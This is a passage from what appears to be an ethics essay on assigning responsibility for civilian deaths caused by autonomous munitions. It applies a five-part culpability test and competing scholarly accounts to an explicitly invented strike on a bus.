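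2. **Power.** Could they have changed the weapon, the plan or the assignment of tasks?
3. **Knowledge.** What did they know, and what did their role require them to find out?
4. **Alternatives.** What else could they have done, and at what cost?
5. **Excuse.** What reason do they give, and does it cover everything they failed to do?

People are culpable for a gap that contributed to a death if all five entries count against them. Otherwise they are not to blame, but the gap remains, and whoever now has power over it has a duty to repair it.

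People who cannot fill a gap themselves can fulfil their duty by reporting it. The duty to act then passes to whoever receives the report. This prevents an inquiry from blaming junior staff for problems they reported, and from excusing superiors who read the warning and did not act on it.

To establish people's duties and excuses, investigators have to supplement the control analysis by reading contracts, orders and job descriptions and hearing from the people concerned. A review body like the one Verdiesen proposes, with the power to demand explanations after a mission, could do this.

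### The strike on the bus

Suppose the army has added the 30-second hold to the munitions but made no other repairs. Three munitions detect something at the same moment. The first two images show enemy radar vehicles, and the operator allows those strikes. The third shows a bus, but an abort would arrive 5 seconds too late, and the passengers die. The bus had entered the search area only a minute earlier.

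The inquiry's findings, like the rest of the example, are invented.

| Gap and person | Duty | Power | Knowledge | Alternatives | Excuse | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little time for a third abort (nominal): operator | Stop strikes on wrong objects, report problems | One abort at a time | Had trained with two alerts at most | None in the time | Worked as fast as possible | Repair only |
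| No limit on simultaneous strikes (missing): manufacturer's safety manager | Tell the army about known limits of the design | Could add a limit or a warning | Had seen a simulation in which the third abort came too late | Put a warning in the manual | The contract required time for only one abort | Culpable |
| No trial with three alerts (nominal): head of trials | Establish and report where the weapon is safe | Could recommend, but not refuse, the weapon | Knew that the trials had stopped at two alerts | Ask for more trials | Did ask, in writing | Repair only |
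| The same gap: procurement official | Refuse or restrict weapons that are not ready | Could do either | Had read the trial report | Allow only two munitions per operator | Units needed the weapon urgently | Culpable |
| No order to end the search (missing): headquarters staff | Assign the tasks for a mission | Could give the commander this order and a drone to watch the road | Had not noticed the gap | Assign both | Ending the search takes a minute or two, too long to save this bus | Repair only |
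| Old traffic map (nominal): planning staff | Keep the search away from civilians | Could shrink the area | Knew about the road and the age of the map | Leave out the road | The manual said the operator could stop any wrong strike | Disputed |
| False picture of the risk (nominal): unit commander | Decide whether to launch | Could wait or launch fewer munitions | Knew that mistakes happen, but not about the third alert | Launch two munitions | Relied on the manual and the plan | Disputed |

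The munitions' software has no row because it cannot have duties or offer excuses. Its mistake about the bus may be nobody's fault if the engineers tested the software properly and reported its error rate. The army added the hold because it expected such mistakes.

#### Who is culpable

The contract may excuse the safety manager for the software's lack of a limit on simultaneous strikes, but not for the claim in the manual that the operator could stop any wrong strike. The procurement official can plead urgency for buying the weapon quickly, but restricting each operator to two munitions would not have caused any delay. The manager deserves more blame than the official because the manager knew that the third abort would fail, while the official knew only that nobody had tested three alerts.

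The proposals leave these two people little room to deny responsibility. Schulzke includes a weapon's creators and civilian superiors among those responsible. The manager understood the weapon and could understand that others might blame the manufacturer, so the strike traces to the manager. Miller would count the failure to report as grounds for responsibility. Wood assumes that companies act in good faith, which the manager failed to do by staying silent.

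#### Who only has something to repair

The operator could not have known that the third image was the urgent one. This result would be different if the operator had seen three alerts coincide in an exercise and told nobody. The head of trials reported the problem to someone with the power to act on it.

The headquarters staff are a harder case because they left a dangerous gap, but filling it would not have saved these passengers. They are therefore not culpable for the deaths. Himmelreich's approach gives a reason to hold them responsible anyway, because it ties responsibility to the risks people take rather than to outcomes. The staff exposed everyone on that road to danger for 40 minutes, and they should have to explain why, even though a different fault killed the passengers.

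#### Where the proposals disagree

Schulzke would assign the commander a share of the responsibility based on their position in the chain of command alone. Himmelreich would require the commander to explain the launch, but would blame them only if trusting the manual had been negligent. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the commander's responsibility would depend on whether they could have checked the weapon's limits. If the manual made that impossible, responsibility shifts back to the manufacturer. Miller would hold the commander jointly responsible with the others who decided to use the weapon, because the operator had no time to judge the third image. In Wood's terms, the commander had control, and the dispute is about competence.

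The commander should answer for the launch but, on these findings, does not deserve blame for it. Commanders must be able to rely on an official manual, because they cannot repeat the manufacturer's simulations before every mission. A single warning from an operator or a colleague that three alerts were too many would make the commander blameworthy.

The planners have a weaker excuse. Their task was to keep the search away from civilians, and they knew about the road and the age of the map. Wood's account makes the strongest case against them, because it treats the limits set before launch as the control, and the planners set those limits too wide. Umbrello would note that the briefing had not accepted these deaths and would look to the design, the source of the false promise in the manual. Both are partly right. The promise misled the planners, but the operator's veto was there to catch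 mistakes that careful planning had missed, and they used it as a reason to plan less carefully. They deserve some blame, though less than the manager who knew that the veto could fail.

#### Who has to make the repairs

The duty to repair applies even while these disputes are unresolved. The ministry can order the manufacturer to limit simultaneous strikes to two, and headquarters can give the commander an order that ends the search. The ministry can also make one named officer responsible for approving the number of munitions per operator, and require the manufacturer and the test staff to send that officer all timing results. If three alerts then coincide on a later mission and the third strike kills civilians, investigators will know to question that officer first.
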